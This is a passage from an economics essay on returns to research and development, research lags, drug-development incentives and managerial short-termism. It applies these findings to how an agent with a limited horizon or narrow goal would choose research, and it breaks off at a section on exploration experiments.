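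The December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* puts the yearly return on nondefence research at 140% to 210%, before subtracting about 16% for depreciation. An earlier version gave 150% to 300%. Without NASA's budget, most of the estimates are similar but much less certain, because their precision depends heavily on the space race.

At a discount rate of 7%, the preferred return of 171% means a dollar of research adds 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $7.43, to national income. The Congressional Budget Office's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development* (2025) gives $7.60. The formula used to get $7.43 does not include any delay between spending on research and using its results. If the gains started five years later, they would be worth a little over $5.

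Some of the benefits also go abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, studied 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019 and found that US research funding raised their productivity after about 12 years. They roughly calculate that the United States captures only half of the worldwide benefit of its nondefence research.

### How long research takes

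Companies usually start to benefit from their own research within a few years. According to Jones and Summers, Mansfield and colleagues found in 1971 that the median time from research to product launch was three years. In a 1982 survey by Ravenscraft and Scherer, 45% of firms reported a delay of one to two years, 40% reported two to five years, and only 5% reported more than five. The full benefit takes longer. A 1971 study of 19 manufacturing industries found that growth continued until the ninth year after the research. The delays before launch may be short partly because companies avoid slow projects.

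University research takes longer to reach the market. In 1991, Mansfield reported on products and processes that 76 large American firms would have developed much later, or not at all, without recent academic research. On average, about seven years passed between the academic finding and its first commercial use. James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic research takes about 20 years to raise productivity in the relevant industry. The two figures are compatible because a whole industry takes longer to change than one firm takes to launch a product.

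In a 2017 study, Ahmadpoor and Jones traced the links between US patents and scientific papers. When a patent cited a paper directly, the paper had appeared on average six years before the patent application. Other papers contributed to patents only through later research, but even those many citations away from a patent began to contribute within 20 years.

Agricultural research can take even longer to pay off. Julian Alston and colleagues estimated in 2011 that public agricultural research in the United States has its largest effect on productivity about 24 years after the money is spent, and they allowed for effects up to 50 years after. They found benefits of $32 per dollar spent, including gains to other states, but a yearly return of only about 10% because the benefits come so late.

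In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, the rise in productivity becomes clear 8 to 15 years after Congress changes the budget. Part of this delay comes before the research, because spending hardly changes for the first year and a half. Spending peaks after about six years, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rises only after seven or eight. An agent that already has money, equipment and trained researchers could avoid some of this wait.

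### Which agents should decline

Suppose research costs 100 and then saves 20 a year, which is at the lower end of Hall and colleagues' range for private returns. We can put two measured lags into the break-even condition, the three years Mansfield found for company research and the 20 years Adams found for academic research.

| Discount rate | Shortest worthwhile horizon with a 3-year lag | Shortest worthwhile horizon with a 20-year lag |
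|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 25 years |
| 3% | 9 years | 31 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 43 years |
| 10% | 14 years | Never worthwhile |
| 15% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

With no end date, the research is worthwhile at discount rates up to about 13% for the short lag and 6% for the long one. An agent with a ten-year horizon could therefore have good reason to develop products but no reason to do basic research, unless it could sell the results early.

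At a 10% discount rate and with no end date, research with a 20-year lag must save about 74 a year to break even, compared with 13.5 for research with a three-year lag.

The table assumes that the savings never shrink. If they fell by 20% a year, the lowest rate suggested by firms' market values in Hall's data, research with a three-year lag would be worth 69 at a discount rate of 5%, and the agent should decline it even with no end date. How long an invention stays useful to its owner can therefore matter as much as how long it takes to develop.

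### Returns to an economy and returns to one agent

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research returns 21% to the company that does it and 55% to society. A company that needs a 30% return should therefore decline the research, even though society would gain from it. In *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding*, González, Montecino and Ramaswamy (2025) write that private agents invest too little in research because the returns may be too risky, too distant or too diffuse. A longer time horizon helps only with distant returns.

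An agent without rivals wouldn't lose profits to imitators, but it couldn't count on earning the social return. Much of that return consists of things people value, such as better medicines and cheaper goods. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would gain from a new way to make steel but have no use for most medical research.

Average returns are also a poor guide to how a single project will turn out. Jones and Summers describe a study of a venture capital firm whose partners scored new companies before investing. The scores barely predicted how well the companies later did. If investors can't tell good projects from bad ones, the next project they fund may be about as good as the average, but an agent that can fund only one project still risks failure.

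### How much growth comes from research?

In their baseline calculation, Jones and Summers attribute all growth in income per person to research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that research accounts for only a modest share of growth, and that better management, learning on the job and investment in capital also matter a great deal. They concluded that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work rather than research.

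Jones and Summers consider several of these other sources. If research raises productivity directly and capital accounts for the rest of growth, the benefit falls from $13.30 per dollar to $8.90. If new ideas are useful only after firms build them into new equipment, the cost of that equipment counts too, and the benefit falls to between $4.00 and $5.30 per dollar of combined spending.

They reply that much of the other growth still depends on research. In standard growth theory, capital investment can't raise income per person indefinitely without new technology. Workers often learn to build an aeroplane more cheaply, but only after someone has designed it.

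Some improvements may need no investment. Economists call this the Horndal effect, after a Swedish ironworks that became more productive without any formal investment. If half of all growth came this way, the benefit would fall to as little as $2 per dollar spent. This figure follows from a combination of Jones and Summers's own assumptions, yet they conclude that it is difficult to find an average return below $4.

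Research can have a high return even if it causes only a small share of growth, because it costs so little compared with national income. At a discount rate of 5%, it would pay for itself if it caused 7.5% of growth, or about 10% allowing for the 6.5-year delay. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of business productivity growth since the war to nondefence government research alone. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right about research's share of growth, that isn't a reason to spend less on it.

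### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Past returns may overstate future ones if each improvement takes more research than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the growth produced by a given research effort had halved about every 13 years.

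Growth has stayed roughly constant while research effort has increased, but the return to extra research isn't necessarily low. Jones and Summers considered two explanations for this pattern. If earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas, additional researchers may still be productive, and an extra dollar of research could return as much as $11.40. If additional researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, it could return as little as $3.70. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is closer to the truth.

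For a single agent, the project with a five-year lag costs 100 and brings savings worth 311 at a discount rate of 5%. If the cost of an equally useful improvement doubles every 13 years, that cost will exceed 311 after about 21 years. The agent should then stop looking for improvements of this kind unless its goal has grown.

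## Drug development as a test of market size and waiting time

Under the break-even condition, research is more attractive when the goal is larger and less attractive when the delay is longer. Economists have tested both predictions on drug development. It suits these tests because the cost of developing a drug is largely fixed, economists can estimate the number of patients from population and health records, and trials take longer for some diseases than for others.

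*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) cites accounting estimates that each new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop. The cost is probably higher today if regulatory approval keeps getting more expensive, which Dubois and colleagues thought plausible.

These estimates are disputable because they depend on how economists count failures and waiting. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), put a company's expected spending on clinical trials at about $16 million per vaccine tested. Only 40% of the vaccines that enter trials win approval, so the trials cost about $40 million for each approved vaccine, before counting any earlier research. An economist may also add the return the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At 10% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as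 $259 million.

### An ageing population

Better drugs sell more, so sales are a poor measure of the market a company expected when it began its research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the US population. They measured how much people of each age spent on 33 kinds of drug in the late 1990s, then calculated how each market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if only the number and incomes of people in each age group had changed. As the baby boomers aged, markets for drugs that young people use shrank and markets for those that middle-aged people use grew.

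When a market grew by 1% on this measure, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. This probably overstates the effect of scale, because actual markets grew by about 4% for each 1% predicted from population and income alone. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual market size. But new drugs may have caused some of the extra spending, so the true response is hard to estimate. The main weakness of the design is that scientific advances may have happened to favour drugs for middle-aged people in the same years. Acemoglu and Linn allowed for some changes of this kind, including advances in biotechnology, and got similar results.

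They also found that drugs with new active ingredients responded most to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Since research starts 10 to 15 years before approval, companies seem to respond to changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Population changes are unusually easy to predict, so companies may not look as far ahead when demand is less certain.

### A weaker response

Dubois and colleagues compared the number of drugs with new active ingredients for each disease class with the revenue companies could expect from them. A 1% larger market led to only 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, a market has to be about 50% larger to produce 10% more drugs.

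On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion of extra revenue. Dubois and colleagues put the cost of making and distributing drugs at nearly half of revenue, which leaves about $1.25 billion for research. This is close to the accounting estimates. The main weakness is that nobody can observe the revenue companies expected, so the result depends on how economists estimate it. Counting drugs also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a cure.

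A weak response makes sense if companies have already made the easy discoveries. A larger market changes a company's decisions only on projects that were just short of breaking even, and there may be few of these.

The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a study that found a stronger response after Medicare Part D extended US government insurance for older people to cover outpatient prescription drugs. In that study, a 1% larger market led to about 2.8% more drug approvals. Larger markets attract more drug development in all of these studies, but the estimates differ too much to predict how many new drugs a given increase would bring.

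### Three vaccine policies

Finkelstein studied three US policies that made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986, the government set up a fund that protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to pay for flu vaccination. The policies were meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, so new discoveries are unlikely to explain their timing.

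Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each of the six affected diseases or disease groups. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year relative to trends for other diseases. The number of approved vaccines also rose, but only about seven years after a policy took effect. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development for each extra dollar of annual revenue they could expect.

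The main weakness is that Finkelstein could study only a few diseases, all of which already had vaccines. Trials increased about a year after each policy began, which suggests companies already had candidates they could test. She found no clear increase in animal tests or patent applications, though her data on earlier research were less reliable. For most of the diseases, she judged the extra research wasteful because the new vaccines mainly took customers from existing ones.

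Later evidence also suggests that basic research responds less to demand. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D was introduced. A larger market may therefore encourage companies to finish projects that are already possible without leading to much new science.

### Promising to buy a vaccine that doesn't exist yet

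Some diseases affect many people but offer companies little revenue. The economist Michael Kremer argued that malaria gets too little research because the people who have it can't pay much for a cure. One solution is an advance purchase commitment, in which a government or donor promises to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it.

Suppose a malaria vaccine costs $500 million to develop, takes ten years and then has ten years of patent protection. A company with a discount rate of 5% would need a profit of about $105 million a year to break even, even if success were certain. If ordinary buyers would provide only $50 million of that profit, a donor could promise to buy enough vaccine to provide the other $55 million. A company with a 10% discount rate would need $215 million a year, so the donor would have to provide $165 million, three times as much.

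The commitment makes the goal larger without making the research faster or cheaper. The donor pays nothing if the research fails, whereas a research subsidy is spent either way. But the company has to trust the promise. Finkelstein notes that governments may be tempted to take advantage of a company once it has paid for the research. The buyer could then demand a lower price, and the company might accept because it can't recover what it has spent. A binding contract reduces this risk.

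### Why some cancer drugs take longer to test

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, used cancer trials to study the effect of delay. US regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. That evidence takes much longer to collect when most patients would survive for many years without the drug than when most would die within a year or two.

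Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 differed in how long they took and who paid for them. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, which about 20% of patients survive for five years. That trial took three years, and a private company paid for it. The other tested a treatment for cancer that hadn't spread, which about 80% of patients survive for five years. It took 18 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for it.

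Budish and colleagues compared survival rates with the number of trials between 1973 and 2011 for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread widely had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials, while those that hadn't spread had a survival rate of about 70% and about 6,000 trials. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the groups, each increase of 10 percentage points in the survival rate went with 8.7% fewer trials. These figures count trials, so they don't show how much money went into each group.

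### Getting an answer sooner

Companies might run fewer trials for early cancers because better treatments are scientifically harder to develop, or because patients are less willing to pay for treatment. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations by studying leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. For these cancers, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. In leukaemia, for example, doctors can count blood cells to see whether a drug is working.

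Blood cancers had more than twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials didn't fall as survival rose. When patients had little chance of surviving five years, so a surrogate endpoint would save little time, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attract more research just because they are easier to treat. Budish and colleagues roughly estimated that shortening the delay by one year increases research by 7% to 23%.

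But even a perfectly patient organisation would prefer to get results sooner. To test whether companies avoid long trials more than is good for society, Budish and colleagues compared companies with public funders. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and 13.0% fewer private ones. The private decline is about one and a half times as steep, though Budish and colleagues call it 35% larger because they divide the difference by the private figure. Nearly all trials with a named sponsor that lasted more than 20 years had public funding.

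About half of all trials had no named sponsor, which limits the comparison. Public funders may also deliberately support research that companies neglect, so their choices aren't a direct measure of what is best for society.

### Impatience or patents?

A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it. Drug companies usually apply before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. The table shows how this affects a drug that would earn a profit of 1 a year, assuming that the company applies for the patent when the trial starts, the drug succeeds, and copies remove all the profit once the patent expires.

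| Company's discount rate | Patent | Value with a 3-year trial | Value with an 18-year trial | Loss from the longer trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never expires | 17.2 | 8.1 | 53% |
| 10% | Never expires | 7.4 | 1.7 | 78% |
| 5% | 20 years | 9.9 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 10% | 20 years | 6.1 | 0.3 | 95% |

A patient company with a 20-year patent loses more from a long trial than an impatient company whose patent never expires. A shortage of long trials is therefore weak evidence that companies are impatient. Budish and colleagues separate impatience from patent expiry in their model, but they say their data can't show which matters more.

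A change in patent law could help show whether companies avoid long trials because they lose patent time or because they are impatient. If every patent gave a fixed number of years of protection from the date of approval, a long trial would no longer reduce the time a drug is sold under patent. If companies still avoided long trials more than is best for society, the cause would be impatience. US law already goes part of the way by giving some drugs an extra half-year of protection for each year in trials, up to five extra years.

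Drug Discovery News quoted Heidi Williams, one of the economists who did the study, as saying that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

### Counting the lost years of life

Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. Budish and colleagues calculated that if other cancers had followed the same pattern, their five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which they converted into about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. Across all US patients diagnosed with one of these other cancers in 2003, this adds up to about 890,000 years of life.

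They valued these years at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. At their value of $100,000 per year of life, that interval runs from 70,000 to 1.7 million years. The estimate covers the whole loss from slower trials, including the loss from research that even a patient funder would put off, so it doesn't measure the harm from companies' impatience or from patents.

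One objection is that screening can raise survival rates by finding cancers earlier, even if nobody lives longer. But screening increased most for cancers such as breast and prostate cancer, so this bias would make the advantage of blood cancers look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that many cancers may have no good surrogate endpoint. For example, a drug might lower prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer, without helping patients live longer.

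Finding a reliable surrogate can itself take decades. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Companies could then win approval for many heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting to see how many patients died. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study, because its rivals could use the results too.

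### What applies to other agents

A patent's expiry can act as a time horizon even for a company that cares about the distant future. The cancer results are therefore more useful for predicting how an agent will act if it expects to lose the benefit of its research on a fixed date than for estimating the effect of a high discount rate. An agent that doesn't depend on patents may still prefer quicker research, as public funders did.

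How an agent responds to market size also depends on its goals. A drug company responds to how much patients, insurers and governments will pay. An agent that wants to cure as many people as possible would respond to the number of patients instead, so it might work on malaria without a purchase commitment.

The estimates also describe a whole industry, in which a slightly larger market makes a few more projects worthwhile. A single agent with one possible project may not invest until its goal is large enough for the research to break even.

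## What happens to research when managers' horizons shorten

Budish and colleagues couldn't tell whether drug companies avoid long trials because they are impatient or because their patents run out. Studies of managers can better separate these explanations, because a manager's horizon sometimes changes while the company's possible projects stay the same. A chief executive who is about to retire or sell shares may have little to gain from a discovery five years away, even if its value to the company hasn't changed.

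### Why cutting research raises profit now

Under US accounting rules, companies subtract research spending from profit as soon as they spend the money, but they spread the cost of a machine over the years they use it. In Terry (2023), *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, research and development (R&D) equals about 60% of profits at a typical company in the data.

Suppose a company is heading for a profit of 100 after spending 60 on research, but stock analysts have forecast 103. It can meet the forecast by cutting its research by 5%. Delaying the purchase of a machine that costs 3 and lasts ten years would raise this year's profit by only 0.3.

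Cutting good research can help a manager who is about to sell shares, because investors often can't tell whether a company has cut good projects or bad ones. If they could see what the research was worth, the share price would fall by the value of the lost research, and the cut wouldn't help the manager.

Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that managers may cut worthwhile investment even when investors know they do it. Suppose investors assume every company has added 3 to its profit by cutting research, so they subtract 3 when they value it. On average, the cuts don't mislead investors. But a company that doesn't cut its research reports 100 instead of 103, and investors who subtract 3 mistake it for a weaker business. Each manager therefore has a reason to cut, although shareholders would be better off if all managers stopped.

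### What executives say, and what they do before leaving

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of more than 400 financial executives in 2005. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) reports that 80% said they would cut discretionary spending on R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. According to Terry, almost half would rather turn down a project that adds to the company's value than miss the analysts' forecast.

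The survey shows that executives recognise the temptation, but it doesn't measure how much research they give up. The 80% includes executives who would cut only advertising, and a cut could be large or trivial.

In a 1991 study of actual spending in industries that do a lot of research, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years in office. The reductions were smaller when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares, which would still be worth something after retirement. This fits the horizon explanation, but a change in strategy could also lead a company both to replace its chief executive and to cut research.

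Brian Bushee studied shareholders instead. In a 1998 paper, he selected US companies whose profits had fallen by little enough that cutting R&D could reverse the fall. Managers were less likely to cut R&D when institutions such as pension funds owned more of the company, but more likely to when those institutions traded frequently and bought shares that had recently done well. Frequent traders may prefer companies that are about to cut research anyway, so this pattern doesn't prove that they caused the cuts.

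### When share awards vest

Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares and options that they can't sell until the awards vest several years later. Companies usually set the vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how good the company's research ideas are in a particular quarter.

Edmans and colleagues used these dates to study 26,724 quarters of data from 2,043 US companies between 2007 and 2010. The value of a chief executive's vesting equity typically differed by about $2.3 million between one quarter and another. An increase of that size went with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or about $1.8 million for a company of median size, counting both R&D and spending on buildings and equipment. For R&D alone, the estimated fall was about $0.5 million.

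Chief executives also sold more shares in these quarters, and their companies were more likely to announce good news about profits. The share sales clustered just after the good news.

The evidence is less clear about whether the cuts harmed the companies. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) points out that an incentive can change what a chief executive does without reducing long-term value. If chief executives normally invest too much, vesting shares might lead them to cut waste. Edmans and colleagues found no sign of wider cost-cutting, since operating costs didn't fall relative to sales. Boards might also have arranged for shares to vest when they expected fewer good projects, but the results held when the researchers counted only awards at least two years old. Neither test shows directly whether the lost projects were worthwhile.

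Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied a much larger change in incentives. A new accounting rule, FAS 123-R, made US companies count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. This reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%.

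Companies that chose early vesting may have differed from others in many ways, so Ladika and Sautner instead compared companies that had to comply with the rule sooner with those that had to comply later. The two groups were otherwise very similar. The rule took effect with each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply before those whose year ended between January and May. Ladika and Sautner estimated that early vesting reduced total investment by $14 million at the median company that chose it. Over the next year, chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

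The evidence is stronger for investment as a whole than for research. The $14 million includes research and other investment, and in Ladika and Sautner's 2014 draft the fall in R&D was not statistically significant, perhaps because many companies didn't report the figure. The comparison also applies only to companies willing to let options vest early.

Longer vesting periods do not always help. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, modelled a chief executive whom the board might replace before the awards vest. An executive who would lose unvested shares if fired has more reason to produce good results quickly, so the threat of dismissal can shorten the horizon that the vesting period was meant to lengthen.

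### Companies that just meet a forecast

If managers cut research and development (R&D) to meet forecasts, companies that just meet them should increase R&D less than companies that just miss. Terry tested this with data on about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. These companies did about half of all US R&D in 2018.

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
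|---|---|
| Growth in R&D | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 points lower, but not clearly different from zero |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of top executives | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves the next year | 2.8 points lower |

The weaker result for spending on buildings and equipment supports the accounting explanation, because cutting that spending does little to raise this year's profit. The fall in patents makes it less likely that companies simply moved research costs to another line of the accounts.

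Terry says these comparisons aren't causal evidence. Managers partly choose whether to meet the forecast, so the two groups aren't alike. In his model, companies with better prospects have larger research budgets and can more easily find something to cut, so they are overrepresented among those that just meet the forecast.

To estimate the cost to the economy, Terry built a model in which managers enjoy running large research programmes. They behave as if R&D were about 9% cheaper than it is, and so want to do too much of it. Boards respond by penalising managers who miss profit forecasts, which raises the cost of R&D to managers by an average of 2.4%.

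Without this pressure, the economy in the model would grow by 2.047% a year instead of 2%. That would add about 0.25% to output after five years and about 2.4% after 50. People would be better off by the equivalent of 1.1% more consumption, because other companies and customers would share the benefits of the extra research. But the average company would lose about 1.25% of its value.

The growth estimate is reasonably stable, ranging from 0.018 to 0.060 percentage points a year in Terry's alternative versions. The effect on company value depends more on the model's assumptions. In the model, boards choose the amount of pressure that maximizes their company's value, and they can choose none, so pressure can't lower company value on average. In an earlier version that Terry described on VoxEU, short-term pressure reduced company value by about 1% and growth by about 0.1 percentage points.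 Whether shareholders gain from the pressure therefore depends on whether managers would do too much research without it, which nobody has observed directly.

### Interest rates and companies' own discount rates

A manager can also turn down research because the company's cost of capital has risen. For the earlier project, which costs 100, takes five years and then saves 20 a year, raising the discount rate from 5% to 6% reduces the value of the savings from 311 to 247. That project is still worthwhile, but a project that just broke even at 5% would no longer be worth funding.

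In 2023, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann studied how unexpected changes in US monetary policy affect innovation. After interest rates rose by one percentage point, R&D spending fell by about 1% to 3% over the next one to three years. Venture capital investment fell by about 25%, which fits the evidence that young companies find it hard to finance research without outside investors. Patenting in important technologies fell by up to 9% within two to four years.

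These figures don't isolate the effect of the discount rate. Higher interest rates also reduce what customers spend, so companies have less cash for research and expect to sell less of what they invent. But a change in policy may last only a year or two, so a lasting rise in the discount rate could have a larger effect.

Companies don't always apply the market's rate to their own projects. Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber collected the discount rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors and found that these rates changed much less than the companies' cost of capital. As capital became cheaper over the past two decades, the gap between its cost and the return companies required from a project grew.

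Suppose a company's cost of capital falls from 8% to 5%, but it still requires a return of 15%. Unless it lowers that requirement, it will continue to reject research that costs 100, takes three years and then saves 20 a year, because the project returns only about 13%. Gormsen and Huber's evidence concerns investment in general. A high required return also needn't mean that managers are impatient. They may use it to allow for optimistic forecasts, or because they have time to supervise only the best projects.

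### The case against a short-termism problem

Since at least the late 1970s, critics have accused American companies of neglecting the long term. Steven Kaplan argued in 2017 that if they had been right, companies should have had low profits after skipping worthwhile investments for more than 30 years. Instead, US corporate profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy, and investors continued to pay high prices for shares. Kaplan also reasoned that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital and private equity funds should have earned exceptional returns by taking them up. He found little evidence that they had.

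US companies' total spending on research also rose, from about 1% of national income in 1980 to about 2.5% in 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures. If shorter horizons had been the main influence on research, this share should have fallen.

Kaplan's evidence is persuasive against the claim that short-term pressure has crippled American companies, but much weaker against the claim that it has had a small effect. Nobody could detect a loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year by looking at profits, which also rise when companies face less competition. If Terry's published model is right, we should even expect high company values, because most of the loss falls on people who don't own the company that cuts its research. And research spending can rise for other reasons, such as the growth of software and biotechnology, and still be lower than it would have been without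 the pressure.

Studies of company ownership also disagree about whether the stock market discourages research. Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales found in 2013 that companies with more institutional shareholders produced more heavily cited patents. They suggested that institutions watch managers closely enough to tell bad luck from bad management, which makes it safer for managers to take risks.

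Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns to compare listed companies with similar private ones. Listed companies invested more, especially in R&D, and companies devoted a larger share of their investment to R&D after going public. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, using a different sample of private companies, had found that listed companies invested less overall.

Shai Bernstein's 2015 study may explain part of the disagreement. He compared companies that went public with companies that had planned to but withdrew after share prices fell. At the companies that went public, in-house inventions became less important and many of the best inventors left. But these companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from other companies. A public company can therefore spend more on technology while doing less of the early research itself.

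### The decline of corporate science

Large American companies once ran laboratories that did much basic science. Researchers at Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found in 2018 that the number of papers by company scientists fell in many industries between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, but they valued its patents about as much as before.

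Shorter horizons are one possible reason for the decline, since basic science takes longest to pay off. But then the value of patents should have fallen too, because a patent can also take years to earn money. Arora and colleagues linked the decline to globalisation and to companies operating in fewer industries. The narrower range of industries fits Nelson's argument about basic research, since a company that makes only telephones gains less from a discovery about materials than one that also makes computers and batteries.

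Companies may also have bought more of their science from others. US universities gained the right to patent federally funded inventions in 1980, and many small companies were founded to develop them. A large company could then wait to see which ideas worked and buy those.

Leaks of research to rivals probably mattered too. In a 2021 study of 800,000 corporate publications, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that companies did more scientific research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. A change in managers' horizons alone wouldn't produce this difference. Impatience may still have contributed, but the decline of the laboratories is weak evidence that it did.

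### Would less frequent reporting help?

If profit forecasts lead managers to cut research, one remedy is to publish profits less often. On 5 May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. President Trump had recommended a change of this kind in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

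The SEC's chairman gave somewhat different reasons for allowing half-yearly reporting than the critics of short-termism did. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that companies and their investors should be able to choose how often the companies report, and that this choice would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. The CFA Institute and other professional bodies objected that half-yearly reports would widen gaps in what investors know and raise costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

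The proposal wasn't yet in force in November 2026. That month, the US audit regulator proposed a change to make it easier for companies that switch to semiannual reporting to raise capital, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the SEC to finalize some of its main public-company proposals in early 2027, but warned that a later administration might not keep the reforms.

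The SEC began requiring half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970, a history that Persson (2026) covers in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that investment fell substantially at companies that had to start reporting more often, compared with companies that already did. However, the study measured spending on physical assets, and companies then followed different accounting rules for research.

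More recent evidence from Britain points the other way. Companies there had to publish quarterly updates from 2007 until 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shiva Rajgopal found that neither the start nor the end of this requirement had a clear effect on investment. Fewer than 10% of companies stopped publishing the updates in the first year after the requirement ended. The British updates could be brief descriptions without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American reports do.

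An optional rule will probably have a small effect on research if US companies respond in the same way. A company that switches will still have a half-yearly forecast to meet.

### Which projects a shorter horizon removes

The measured effects are mostly modest: a few percentage points of R&D growth, or $0.5 million a year at a median company. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a manager will sell a fraction *a* of their shares this year and keep the rest until the research pays off. Investors lower the company's value by what it spends on research, and give it no credit for the project until they see the results. The manager should fund a project only if:

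present value of the savings > cost / (1 − a)

A manager who will sell a quarter of their shares this year will fund a project that costs 100 only if it is worth at least 133. This rules out a project worth 120, which shareholders would want, but not the earlier project worth 311. The manager would be better off dropping that one only if they were selling more than 68% of their shares this year. If investors mistake a single year's low profit for a lasting problem, the share price falls further and the manager will reject more projects.

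Most chief executives keep a large stake in later results. In Edmans and colleagues' sample, no equity vested in 62% of quarters. In the other quarters, an average of about $2.1 million vested, while chief executives held an average of $5.7 million in awards vesting after that year. A research cut that raised the share price by 1% this quarter would add about $21,000 to the vesting shares, while a lasting fall of 1% would take about $57,000 from the later awards.

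The managers in these studies therefore put more weight on the near future but still cared about what came after it. If a manager sold every share this year and cared only about the proceeds, *a* would be 1 and no project would qualify, however valuable. An agent that cares about nothing after a cut-off date is in the same position if the research ends later than that, so we can't predict its behaviour from companies that trimmed their research budgets by a few per cent.

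The effect of a shorter horizon also depends on the agent's original goal. Managers who like research for its own sake may do too much of it, and in Terry's model some short-term pressure brings their choices closer to what their shareholders want. An agent that values research only for its results doesn't have this excess, so a shorter horizon would make it give up projects that serve its original goal.

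## Experiments on exploration with people and language models

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the time horizon, whereas studies of managers can't fully separate the effect of a short horizon from the effects of other differences between companies. Most of these experiments use bandit problems, in which exploring means trying an unfamiliar option rather than inventing one.

### One choice left or six

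Wilson and colleagues introduced the "horizon task" in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Participants choose between two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. Feng, Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (2021). Each play pays 1 to 100 points. For the first four plays, participants have to use the machine shown on the screen. In some games they play one machine three times and the other once, and in others they play each machine twice. They then get either one free choice or six.

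The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games, because participants have played the same number of times by then. As in the bandit models, trying the less familiar machine should be worth more in a long game.

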